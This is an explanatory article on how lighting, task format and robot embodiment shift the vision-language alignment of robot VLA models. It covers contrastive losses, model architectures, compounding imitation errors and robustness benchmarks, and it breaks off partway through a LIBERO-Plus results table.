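# Distribution shift in robotic vision: how changes in lighting, task format and robot embodiment affect vision-language alignment

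## How robots use models trained on images and captions

Vision-language alignment is the learned match between what an image shows and the words that describe it. Models learn this match mostly from captioned pictures on the web. Since about 2023, robotics researchers have taken models that already connect the word "carrot" with pictures of carrots and trained them further to produce movements, rather than teaching a robot from scratch what a carrot looks like. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" and outputs motor commands.

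Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. A robot's workbench looks little like the photographs on the web, and the kitchen where the robot ends up may look little like the workbench. The light may be dimmer, the user may ask in another form, or the arm may have a different gripper. A robot that fails after such a shift may have lost the link between word and object, so that it reaches for the wrong thing, or it may identify the right object but fail to grasp it. Both count as failed trials, but they need different repairs, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of where the system combines words and images.

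### Matching pictures with captions

Most of these models use contrastive training, a method that came into wide use with CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first tried to make a model predict the words of each caption, but progress was slow because people describe pictures in so many ways. They then switched to the easier problem of predicting which caption, as a whole, belongs to which picture.

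Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs at a time; for CLIP, $N$ was 32,768. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and a learned projection brings the lists to the same length. The program then rescales every list, treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, to length 1. Write $x_i$ for picture $i$ and $y_j$ for caption $j$. Their product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. A learned scale $t$ multiplies all the similarities, and training minimises

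$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption for picture $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it gives to the correct picture for a caption, out of all the pictures. Each training step therefore makes the encodings of 32,768 true pairs more similar and those of about 1.07 billion false pairs less similar. After training, a user can recognise objects by encoding a few candidate captions and choosing the one most similar to the picture.

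The temperature is $1/t$, and a low temperature turns small differences in similarity into near-certainty. Radford and colleagues capped $t$ at 100, a temperature of 0.01. Suppose that a picture of a carrot has a similarity of 0.30 with "a carrot" and 0.25 with "an orange marker pen" (invented figures, for illustration). At that temperature the scaled scores are 30 and 25, and the right caption gets a probability of

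$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}\approx 0.993$$

or about 99%. Now somebody dims the lamp, and the similarity with "a carrot" drops from 0.30 to 0.24 while the other stays where it was. The scores are 24 and 25, the right caption's probability falls to about 27%, and the marker pen wins. A change of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1 was enough.

Poor light affects the result here because it shrinks the gap between the two captions' similarity scores. If both scores had dropped by 0.06, the answer would have stayed the same. The number of candidate captions also matters. With nine wrong captions at 0.25 instead of one, the right caption gets 94% even in good light. The only augmentation (deliberate alteration of the training images) used for CLIP was a random square crop, so whatever tolerance of poor light the model has came from the variety of the web photographs it was trained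 on.

Most current systems use a later variant. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the contest among all captions with a yes-or-no question about each pair, and named the resulting model SigLIP. Its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one. The learned number $b$ sets the general level of suspicion. Training begins with $t=10$ and $b=-10$, so a pair with zero similarity starts with a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 of being a match, which is sensible when nearly all pairs in a batch are false. No term depends on the rest of the batch, and that saves memory and computing time. Zhai and colleagues found that the variant clearly beats CLIP's loss in batches below about 16,000 pairs and that the gap closes in larger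 ones.

The change of loss makes little difference in the carrot example. *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that users of SigLIP normally still choose among captions by comparing their scores, so $b$, which adds the same amount to every score, cancels out. Both losses also treat every caption from another pair as wrong, a simplification that Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. If a batch contains two photographs of carrots, training pushes each away from the other's caption, even though that caption describes it accurately too.

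### From a camera frame to a movement

CLIP and SigLIP can only score captions they are given. A vision-language model (VLM) can generate text. To build one, developers discard the text encoder and connect the image encoder to a large language model. The encoder now passes on a list of features for each small patch of the image, and an adapter converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. Further training on captions, questions and answers teaches the language model to use these converted features.

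In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine best combinations of encoder and language model all use a version of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. Image size made a large difference to fine detail. With one of these encoders, the score on questions about documents rose from 15.7 for images 224 pixels wide, a size robot models often use, to 24.6 for images 384 pixels wide.

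A VLM no longer computes the cosine similarity. Its features still contain the match between picture and word, and the language model has to extract it from them. The worked example therefore shows how the encoder learned and how small its margins can be, but a robot does not perform this calculation before it moves.

A VLA adds one more stage. The simplest design to follow is the one that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, built so that they could put different VLMs into the same robot policy and compare them. The policy receives one camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels and the instruction "put the carrot on the plate". An encoder that works in patches of 14 pixels cuts the frame into 16 rows of 16 and produces 256 lists of features, $v_1$ to $v_{256}$. The instruction becomes a handful of word tokens, $w_1$ to $w_m$. Behind them comes one extra token, $q$, whose only job is to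 collect what the movement requires:

$$\text{action}=\text{MLP}\big(\text{VLM}(v_1,\dots,v_{256},\,w_1,\dots,w_m,\,q)\big)$$

The language model passes information between the tokens layer by layer. This is where it can match the word "carrot" to the patches that contain the carrot. Connecting a word in the instruction to the right thing in the scene is called grounding. A small network, the MLP, then converts the last layer's list of numbers at $q$ into an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. Each specifies how far the gripper should move from its current position and whether it should be open or closed. A conventional controller converts these movements into motor currents, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle repeats.

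Zhang and colleagues train the whole chain on recorded demonstrations. The loss measures how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrator's and whether the predicted gripper state matches. It doesn't measure whether the model found the carrot. If every demonstration showing this table ended with the carrot on the plate, a policy could reach a low loss without using the word "carrot".

Larger systems build on this plan. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) uses one notation for the whole field, in which a policy is a distribution $\pi(A_t\mid o_t)$ over action chunks $A_t$, given an observation $o_t$. The observation contains images from one or more cameras, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. RT-2, which introduced the term VLA in 2023, wrote its actions as text tokens. Many newer models use a separate "action expert", which starts from random numbers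 and refines them step by step into a smooth chunk.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is one such model. It combines a VLM of 4 billion parameters, 400 million of them in the vision encoder, with an action expert of 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The expert takes the VLM's internal activity as input at every step, but the expert's errors are not used to update the VLM during training, because robot training can make a VLM lose word knowledge.

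### The robot models of late 2026

For several widely used models the route back to a caption-trained encoder is public:

| Robot model | Developer | Language model or VLM it starts from | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Stanford University and others | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | SigLIP and DINOv2 |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma | SigLIP |
| π0.7 | Physical Intelligence | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | SigLIP |
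| GR00T N1.7 | NVIDIA | Cosmos-Reason2-2B, on the Qwen3-VL architecture | SigLIP 2 |

Four robot models from three developers (OpenVLA, π0, π0.7 and GR00T N1.7) inherit their link between pictures and words from one family of encoders, and probably some of its weaknesses too. OpenVLA also uses DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Zhang and colleagues list OpenVLA's components, Kadam and Parsa identify the starting models of π0 and GR00T N1.7, and Ai and colleagues identify that of π0.7. The developers of PaliGemma, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL document the encoders inside those models.

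Other systems are harder to trace. Google DeepMind's newest VLA, which Parada presented on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), belongs to a proprietary line. Kadam and Parsa found no published size for the first model in that line and no account of how its VLM and action module connect. Physical Intelligence publishes code for π0 and π0.5 but offers its latest models through a hosted service, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the models, which means training them further on a smaller, more specific set of data.

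World-action models, a competing family, predict the coming camera frames together with the robot's movements, and most of them begin as video generators. According to Kadam and Parsa, a video model has learned how scenes change over time but is weaker at following and reasoning about language. NVIDIA moved its main line of robot models towards this approach with GR00T 2, which *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced on 9 November. On the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 易 (2026) reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that GR00T 2 was trained on about 403,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots, and that NVIDIA planned to release the weights in December.

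*DINO-WAM* (2026), a smaller world-action model, pairs a frozen DINOv2 image encoder with CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's text features are aligned with CLIP's image features but not with DINOv2's, so the model must learn how words relate to images from its robot data rather than from captions.

NEO-VLA, which researchers at Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia released in November 2026, has no separate image encoder. Pixels pass through one lightweight layer into a network that learned vision and language together. According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), the developers say ordinary encoders lose the edges, local shape and depth that a gripper needs. With the main network frozen, NEO-VLA completed 90.9% of a set of simulated tasks, against 79.5% for a version built on Qwen3-VL. Giving the action module access to the intermediate layers of Qwen3-VL's encoder,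 where such detail might still be present, lowered that version's score to 64.9%, so the detail alone was evidently not enough. Because the two versions use different pretrained networks, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing the encoder.

Zhang and colleagues also identify vision as the weak point. They tested 24 VLMs, some with extra training on robot-related questions, in their common policy across three simulators. A VLM's general ability was a poor predictor of its success at control, and adapting the vision encoder to robot data mattered more than adapting the language part.

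General-purpose models can now control robots too, without this special construction. 易 cites a score of 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the RoboLab-120 benchmark. However, each decision took 18.56 seconds, whereas the fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about 0.124 seconds, which currently makes GR00T 2 the better choice for controlling a moving arm.

### What counts as a shift

Let $x$ stand for the images that a model receives and $y$ for the correct response to them, such as a movement or an answer. Training data are a sample from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

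$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ describes how often each image occurs, and $p(y\mid x)$ describes which response is correct for a given image. Distribution shift means that $p_{\text{use}}(x,y)\neq p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, so at least one of these factors has changed.

Changes in lighting alter $p(x)$ but usually leave $p(y\mid x)$ the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the carrot is in the same place in the evening as it was at noon, the same movement still picks it up, even though the pixels differ. A policy that had learned the true rule would keep working, but real policies can fail because they learned it only approximately, and only near the images they had seen. More varied images or features that vary less with lighting can therefore help, without demonstrations of new movements. But if the room is so dark that the carrot can't be distinguished from the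 background, the image no longer determines the right movement, so $p(y\mid x)$ has changed as well.

Task format, the form in which a task is posed and answered, changes $p(y\mid x)$. The correct response to the same photograph may be "a carrot beside a plate", "yes", a pair of pixel coordinates, or a list of numbers for the motors. Even a model that captions images perfectly has learned the wrong rule for moving an arm. More captioned photographs would not correct this, because the model needs examples of the new kind of answer.

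A new embodiment, meaning a different physical build, changes both what the camera sees and which movements are correct. The new gripper appears in the images, and a longer arm needs different joint angles to reach the same object. Moving the camera also changes both, though less obviously. For example, the middle of the frame might correspond to a point 40 centimetres in front of the robot before the camera moves and a different point afterwards, so even an identical image would require a different movement.

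These assignments depend on what $x$ includes. If it also identifies the robot, a single rule can cover several arms, and an unfamiliar arm becomes an unfamiliar input. Kadam and Parsa describe models that receive a learned tag for each robot and dataset, or a text prompt identifying the robot's body. π0.7's prompt specifies whether the commands are for the joints or for the gripper's position. A tag helps most with robots that appeared in training, and the model must still extrapolate to new ones.

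Robots also cause some of their own distribution shift because their mistakes, unlike a captioning model's, affect the next image they receive. When an arm drifts two centimetres off course, the camera captures a scene that no demonstrator produced, the model predicts the next movement slightly less accurately, and the arm drifts further. Predicting movements in chunks reduces this build-up of errors, according to Kadam and Parsa, which is one reason most VLAs that handle objects now do it.

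Whether a change affects $p(x)$ or $p(y\mid x)$ does not determine whether the robot fails to locate an object or locates it but fails to grasp it. Dim light leaves the correct movement unchanged, yet it can prevent the language model from recognizing the carrot or blur the edge that the gripper has to meet. A new arm can make every command wrong even when the model still identifies exactly which image patches show the carrot. Experiments therefore have to test grounding separately from movement, because knowing what changed is not enough to tell which part of the model failed.

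Much of the evidence on these questions comes from LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each task. Its suites vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goal or a mixture of these. According to Kadam and Parsa, recent VLAs complete 97% or more of the standard tasks. Researchers therefore now learn more from altered versions such as LIBERO-Plus, which change the scene after training.

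## What still images and captions do not teach

An image encoder trained on still images and captions can be a robot's weak point even before the robot is trained to move. Captions leave out much of the information needed to control a gripper, and the web may contain few photographs that look like a robot's workbench. Training also scores each image separately, whereas each of a robot's movements changes the next image. Researchers have tested the effects of captions and photographs by changing one or the other and retraining the encoder. A short calculation shows how the link between movements and later images reduces performance.

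### What captions leave out

Somebody who posts a photograph of a carrot might caption it "carrots from our garden" but probably won't mention that the light came from the left, the camera was 60 centimetres away, or the carrot was touching the rim of a plate. The contrastive loss determines how much these omissions matter.

Suppose that the model has to pick the caption of picture $I$ from $N$ candidates. One belongs to the picture and the others come from random other pictures. Let $p(y\mid I)$ be the probability that somebody captioning this picture would write $y$, and let $p(y)$ be the share of all pictures that have this caption. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $j$ is the right one is

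$$\frac{p(y_j\mid I)/p(y_j)}{\sum_{k} p(y_k\mid I)/p(y_k)}$$

CLIP computes this probability with a fraction of the same form, in which $e^{s(I,y)}$ replaces each ratio and $s(I,y)$ is the scaled similarity of picture and caption. The loss is therefore lowest when

$$s(I,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid I)}{p(y)}+c$$

with the same constant $c$ for every pair. Real encoders only approximate this. In the ideal case, though, a picture affects the score only through the captions that people would write for it.

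If people would give the same captions to photographs of a carrot under a bright lamp and under a dim one, the two photographs have identical ideal scores and the model names the carrot equally well in both. Omitting the lamp from captions therefore does no harm to recognition. Photographs of a carrot 40 and 60 centimetres away also get the same captions and ideal scores, but the arm has to reach further for the second. The encoder may still record distance in the features of individual patches, which VLMs use and which the loss constrains only indirectly, but doing so doesn't lower its loss.

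The omission argument can therefore explain why an encoder might represent distance, viewpoint or contact poorly, but not why CLIP would fail to recognise a carrot in dim light. A model that fails in this way has fallen short of the ideal, most likely because it trained on few such pictures.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 photographs in ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset that gives each picture one label. In 94% of cases, the title, description or tags contained the name of the labelled object. The researchers did not count mentions of light, angle or distance, so the figure supports only the part of the argument about objects. Photographers do sometimes mention light when it is the point of the picture. One of the paper's three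 examples is titled "A Phone Call at Night" and tagged "blackandwhite".

Captions appear to affect what an encoder records. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same 10 million web images with the same network design, but used captions only for CLIP. The two were about equally good at general object recognition, with 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO on ImageNet, but CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%). The researchers also compared pairs of pictures that only one encoder represented as similar. CLIP's pairs tended to show the same type of object or the same printed text, while DINO's tended to have similar colours and visual styles.

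Much of this difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues built each encoder into a VLM. The CLIP version was better at reading text in images (47.5% against 40.0%), but the two were nearly equal on general questions (46.2% and 46.0%). At this scale, training with captions seems to have harmed the model's question answering very little. However, none of the questions required estimating distance accurately enough to guide a gripper.

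Changing the captions is a more direct test. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP on a mixture of images that included quick doodles of objects. CLIP's features for doodles were separate from its features for other pictures when half of the doodles' captions named the style, but not when no caption did. The formula predicts this, because a property that captions mention affects the ideal score.

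The change did not make CLIP better at recognising doodles, though. For object types it had never seen as doodles, accuracy was 1.7% with the mixed captions and 0.7% with the neutral ones. Kempf and colleagues found that the network's intermediate layers still processed doodles differently from other pictures. Rewording captions evidently changes an encoder's final features more easily than the processing that leads to them.

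Choosing better captions can help with relations between objects, which matter for an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) selects half of a dataset according to how much individual phrases in each caption matter, without changing the loss. NegCLIP, a variant of CLIP with a modified loss, scored 41.6 on a test of relations after training on the selected half and 37.7 after training on the full dataset. The higher score is still low, so caption selection is at best a partial fix.

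### Varied photographs or a better method

CLIP recognises objects better from some directions than from others, although people call a table a table from any side. In *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP on computer models of objects in 55 categories, each viewed from 144 directions. On average, it named 23.8% correctly. From the best direction for each category, accuracy was 40.1 percentage points higher. Hiding random parts of the image lowered accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.0 points. Computer models look unlike photographs, which probably lowered accuracy overall, but that can't explain the large differences between directions.

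In simulated homes, the researchers found a similar gap of 40.2 points between a random view and the best one. Part of that gap is luck, because they chose the best view of each object after seeing CLIP's answers. They also trained an agent to move to more informative views and combine what it saw, which raised accuracy on the computer models from 29.6% to 53.3% without changing CLIP. A robot could in principle do the same with a wrist camera, but not with only a fixed scene camera.

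In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the object positions and rotations that vision-language models handle worst. On the resulting images, OpenCLIP's and BLIP-2's performance at recognising objects fell by 65% to 80%, and even GPT-4o's performance on captioning and questions fell by nearly 50%. Because the researchers chose these cases for their difficulty, the figures indicate how badly a model can fail, but not how often a robot would meet such a view.

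One explanation is that people photograph tables from standing height and rarely from below. But CLIP was known for handling unfamiliar pictures better than earlier models, and for several years researchers disagreed about whether to credit its training data or its training method. The answer determines whether robot developers should collect different pictures or look for a different loss function.

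To compare models fairly, researchers use a measure called effective robustness. A model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on unfamiliar ones too, so they first fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts one accuracy from the other for conventionally trained models. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

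Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the same test, while CLIP loses about 6. If a conventional model and CLIP both scored 75% on the original, they would score about 63% and 69% on the new version. The 6-point difference between those two scores is CLIP's effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of this advantage: the number of training images, their variety, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the contrastive loss. They trained the same image network on the same ImageNet photographs, once with the Flickr captions and once with plain class labels, and the two versions were about equally robust. They also replaced the captions on 15 million Flickr images with labels found by simple word matching. A model trained with these labels performed about as well as CLIP trained on the same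 images. They concluded that the variety of the images was the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on huge numbers of varied images without labelling them by hand.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) then examined what the variety consisted of, and found that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise came from having seen similar pictures in training. Researchers had taken its skill at recognising drawings as evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar style. But drawings, paintings and the like made up at least 7.9% of a web collection of about 200 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When the team trained CLIP on 57 million photographs, it did noticeably worse on drawings.

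Kempf and colleagues measured this in 2025. They varied the mixture of styles while keeping the amount of data comparable, then tested CLIP on sketches of a fixed group of objects. CLIP chose from the same list of possible answers in every case.

| Pictures in training | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
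| The same, plus sketches of other objects on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test objects | 44.3% |

Adding styles other than sketches raised accuracy by more than 10 points, so CLIP does generalise to some extent, but it remained 14 points behind a model that had seen sketches of the test objects. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the small fall from 30.1% to 28.1% occurred because CLIP learned a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the objects it had seen sketched. Similarly, a robot dataset in which only the cups appear in dim light could teach a model to expect cups whenever the light is dim.

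Recent results differ slightly on the role of language. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP consistently did somewhat better than a classifier trained on labels, which they attribute to its richer captions. Liu and colleagues found CLIP and DINO about equally robust after training on the same images, scoring 53.0% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2. Both results are compatible with a small benefit from captions and a much larger one from varied pictures. However, most of the evidence concerns drawings, and none of these studies varied lighting alone. The case for collecting pictures in many kinds of light assumes, reasonably, that changes in lighting affect models as changes in style do.

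### How small errors add up

A robot can be unreliable over a long task even if its encoder is right about nearly every picture. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell explained why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), before VLAs existed.

Consider a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs at most 1 if it goes wrong. In the situations that a demonstrator meets, the learned policy picks a different movement from the demonstrator's with probability $\varepsilon$. Start the robot and the demonstrator from the same position. As long as the robot copies every movement, it sees what the demonstrator would see, so the probability that its first mistake comes at step $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$. After that mistake it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered. In the worst case this step and all later ones go wrong, which makes $T-i+1$ lost steps. Adding up over all the steps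 at which the first mistake could happen gives

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-i+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon T^2$$

A model that answers questions about $T$ unrelated photographs, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per photograph, makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, doubling the number of photographs from 10 to 20 doubles the expected mistakes from 0.1 to 0.2. For a robot that has the same error rate per step and never recovers from a mistake, doubling the task from 10 to 20 steps raises the expected number of lost steps from 0.53 to 1.97, nearly four times as many. The growth slows in longer tasks because a robot can't lose more steps than the task has.

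If a robot has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of making an error at each step, its chance of completing $T$ steps without error is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With a 1% chance of error per step, it gets through 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. With a 3% chance, it does so about 5% of the time. On a test with still images, a change in lighting that raised the error rate this much would lower accuracy from 99% to 97%, and few people would worry about it.

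Real robots can do better than this if they make fewer decisions or recover from mistakes. A policy that outputs ten movements at a time makes only ten decisions in 100 steps, so at 1% error per decision it would finish without error about 90% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because ten movements may be harder to get right than one. If a robot returns to a familiar situation within $k$ steps of each mistake, the extra error is roughly $k\varepsilon T$, which grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. To recover, the policy needs training examples that start from mistakes, which flawless demonstrations don't include.

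### Tests on robot scenes

Researchers can also show a VLM the kind of scene a robot works in and ask questions about it, without having the model control a robot. Errors in movement then can't cause a wrong answer.

The most detailed such test is *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has 7,183 examples in four groups. The material group covers things like transparent or shiny objects, the viewpoint group covers odd angles and tiny or cut-off objects, the lighting group covers scenes that are too dark or bright, and the geometry group covers hidden, bent, piled-up or cluttered objects. About 2,900 examples come from existing datasets and about 1,700 from the web or the team's own cameras. The team made the other 2,600 with image-editing models, for instance by adding a patch of glare, and annotators checked that each question still had a valid answer. Some questions are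 multiple choice, and others ask the model to mark an object or a free spot in the image.

The edited pictures allow a comparison of the same scene and question before and after the change:

| Model family | Change in points | Original picture | Edited picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | −24.1 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | −16.8 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | −15.5 | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Molmo2 | −0.7 | 12.2% | 11.5% |
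| InternVL3.5 | −0.1 | 10.0% | 9.9% |

InternVL3.5's and Molmo2's scores barely changed because both models were already failing on the original images, so this doesn't show that they are robust. Among the Qwen families, the one with the best original score lost the most. Its lead over Qwen3-VL shrank from 13.3 points to 4.6, which suggests progress on clear images carries over only partly to difficult ones. Flaws that the editing models left in the images may account for some of the loss.

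A version of Qwen3.5 scored highest of the 16 models over the whole benchmark, with 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, although their developers have since released stronger models. These totals need to be read with the test's rules in mind. When a question asks for a box around an object, Wu and colleagues count the answer as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 95% of the total area they cover. A box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by 3% of its width. Only 15.0% of GPT-5.5's boxes were this accurate, but 80.3% passed at a threshold of 50%, so it usually found the right object. The team also limited answers to 64 tokens, which leaves hardly any room to reason first.

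All 16 models scored lowest on either piled-up objects or deformed ones, such as crumpled cloth. The best model scored 27.1% on piles, 55.3% on scenes that were dark throughout and 71.0% on scenes with local glare. The categories contain different pictures and different proportions of the strict box questions, so these scores can't show that piles are harder than darkness in general. Wu and colleagues did find that geometry lowered scores most when models had to locate something, while poor lighting noticeably affected some models on questions about an object's state.

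The team also tried a repair called StressDART, in which one model identifies the problem, an image editor corrects it (by brightening a dark picture, for example) and the VLM answers from the result. Accuracy for a small Qwen3-VL model rose from 43.2% to 48.9%, or 49.0% if it also saw the original picture. An editor can fill in plausible details but can't recover those the camera failed to record, so part of the gain probably came from evidence in the original pixels that the VLM had not used.

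A smaller study with a real arm, *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2025), also examined material. A camera on the gripper photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above. A segmentation program cut out each object, and eight openly available VLMs described it in a few words. The main measure was CIDEr, which compares a description with a human-written one and gives more weight to informative words. All eight models scored lower on the printed objects. Qwen 2.5 VL, the best on real tools, fell from 1.43 to 0.60, and BLIP-2 fell from 0.94 to 0.13.

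LLaVA 1.6 described a black plastic bolt as a firearm, and Mistral Small 3.1 mistook a black wing nut for a filled chocolate. But the comparison between the two sets of objects is imperfect, because only the adjustable wrench, the hammer and the screwdriver appear in both. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts and bolts, which may be harder to recognise from above regardless of material. The human descriptions of the printed objects also all begin with "plastic", so a model that correctly wrote "hammer" would still lose points. With ten objects per set, the study shows that these models make serious mistakes on plain plastic parts, but it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the material.

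Tavella and colleagues also used CLIP itself to score how well each description matched the picture. Every model's average score was within 0.01 of its average on the real tools, even though many of the descriptions were now wrong. A developer who used CLIP to check a robot's perception would have missed these errors.

### Perception in the strongest general models

The robot-scene tests used models that are no longer the best available. General models have improved greatly at simple visual questions. In early 2024, *Eyes Wide Shut?* by Tong, Liu and colleagues reported that people answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than random guessing.

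*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with pictures. The questions form groups of four close variants. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, whereas human volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, a quarter of the total. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so error rates on everyday pictures are probably lower.

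Perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), and 16% of the failed cases involved a partly hidden or overlapping object. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which used harder questions about what can be inferred from a picture, attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and 5% to reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the picture did not show directly.

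More thinking time didn't help much with perception. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of mathematical question groups it answered without error fell by 42.4 points, while the share for visual groups fell by 3.1 points. A robot model that has to act within a fraction of a second may therefore lose little visual accuracy by skipping the reasoning, but a slower model is also unlikely to correct its perception errors through reasoning.

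The study also shows that the models' errors were concentrated on particular questions. A model passed a group only if it answered all four variants correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent and spread evenly over the questions, it would have passed $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, of the groups, but it passed 92.4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, which got 91.2% on single tries, the same calculation gives 23%, but it passed 63.0%. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

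If a robot's errors are concentrated in the same way, it will complete more 100-step tasks without a mistake than the 37% calculated by assuming the steps are independent. But when it does misread a scene, looking again from the same position will often produce the same mistake.

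## Which changes cost robots the most

In the most detailed simulation test, which modifies the standard LIBERO tasks, moving the camera or the arm's starting position hurts a robot's performance far more than changing the lighting. Researchers have to run the policy to measure these effects, and most do so in simulation, where they can change one condition and keep everything else the same. A few other experiments help distinguish failures of perception from failures of movement.

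### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 14,000 altered versions of 40 LIBERO tasks, 500 for each combination of seven kinds of change and four task suites. It tests ten models that had learned the original tasks, without training them further.

| Change | What the researchers altered |
|---|---|
| Camera | The scene camera's distance (up to twice the original), its position around the scene (within 15 to 75 degrees) or its orientation (by 2 to 10 degrees) |
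| Starting pose | The angles of the arm's joints before the task begins |
| Wording | The instruction, rewritten by a language model; a plate could become "the flat surface used for holding food" |
| Light | The light's colour and direction, the highlights on objects, and whether there are shadows |
| Background | The texture of the walls, floor or table |
| Noise | Blur, fog or a glass-like distortion in the images |
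| Layout | Extra objects on the table, or a new position for the target |

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA that outputs several movements at once and also uses a wrist camera. RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that encodes its movements as compressed tokens. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
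|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
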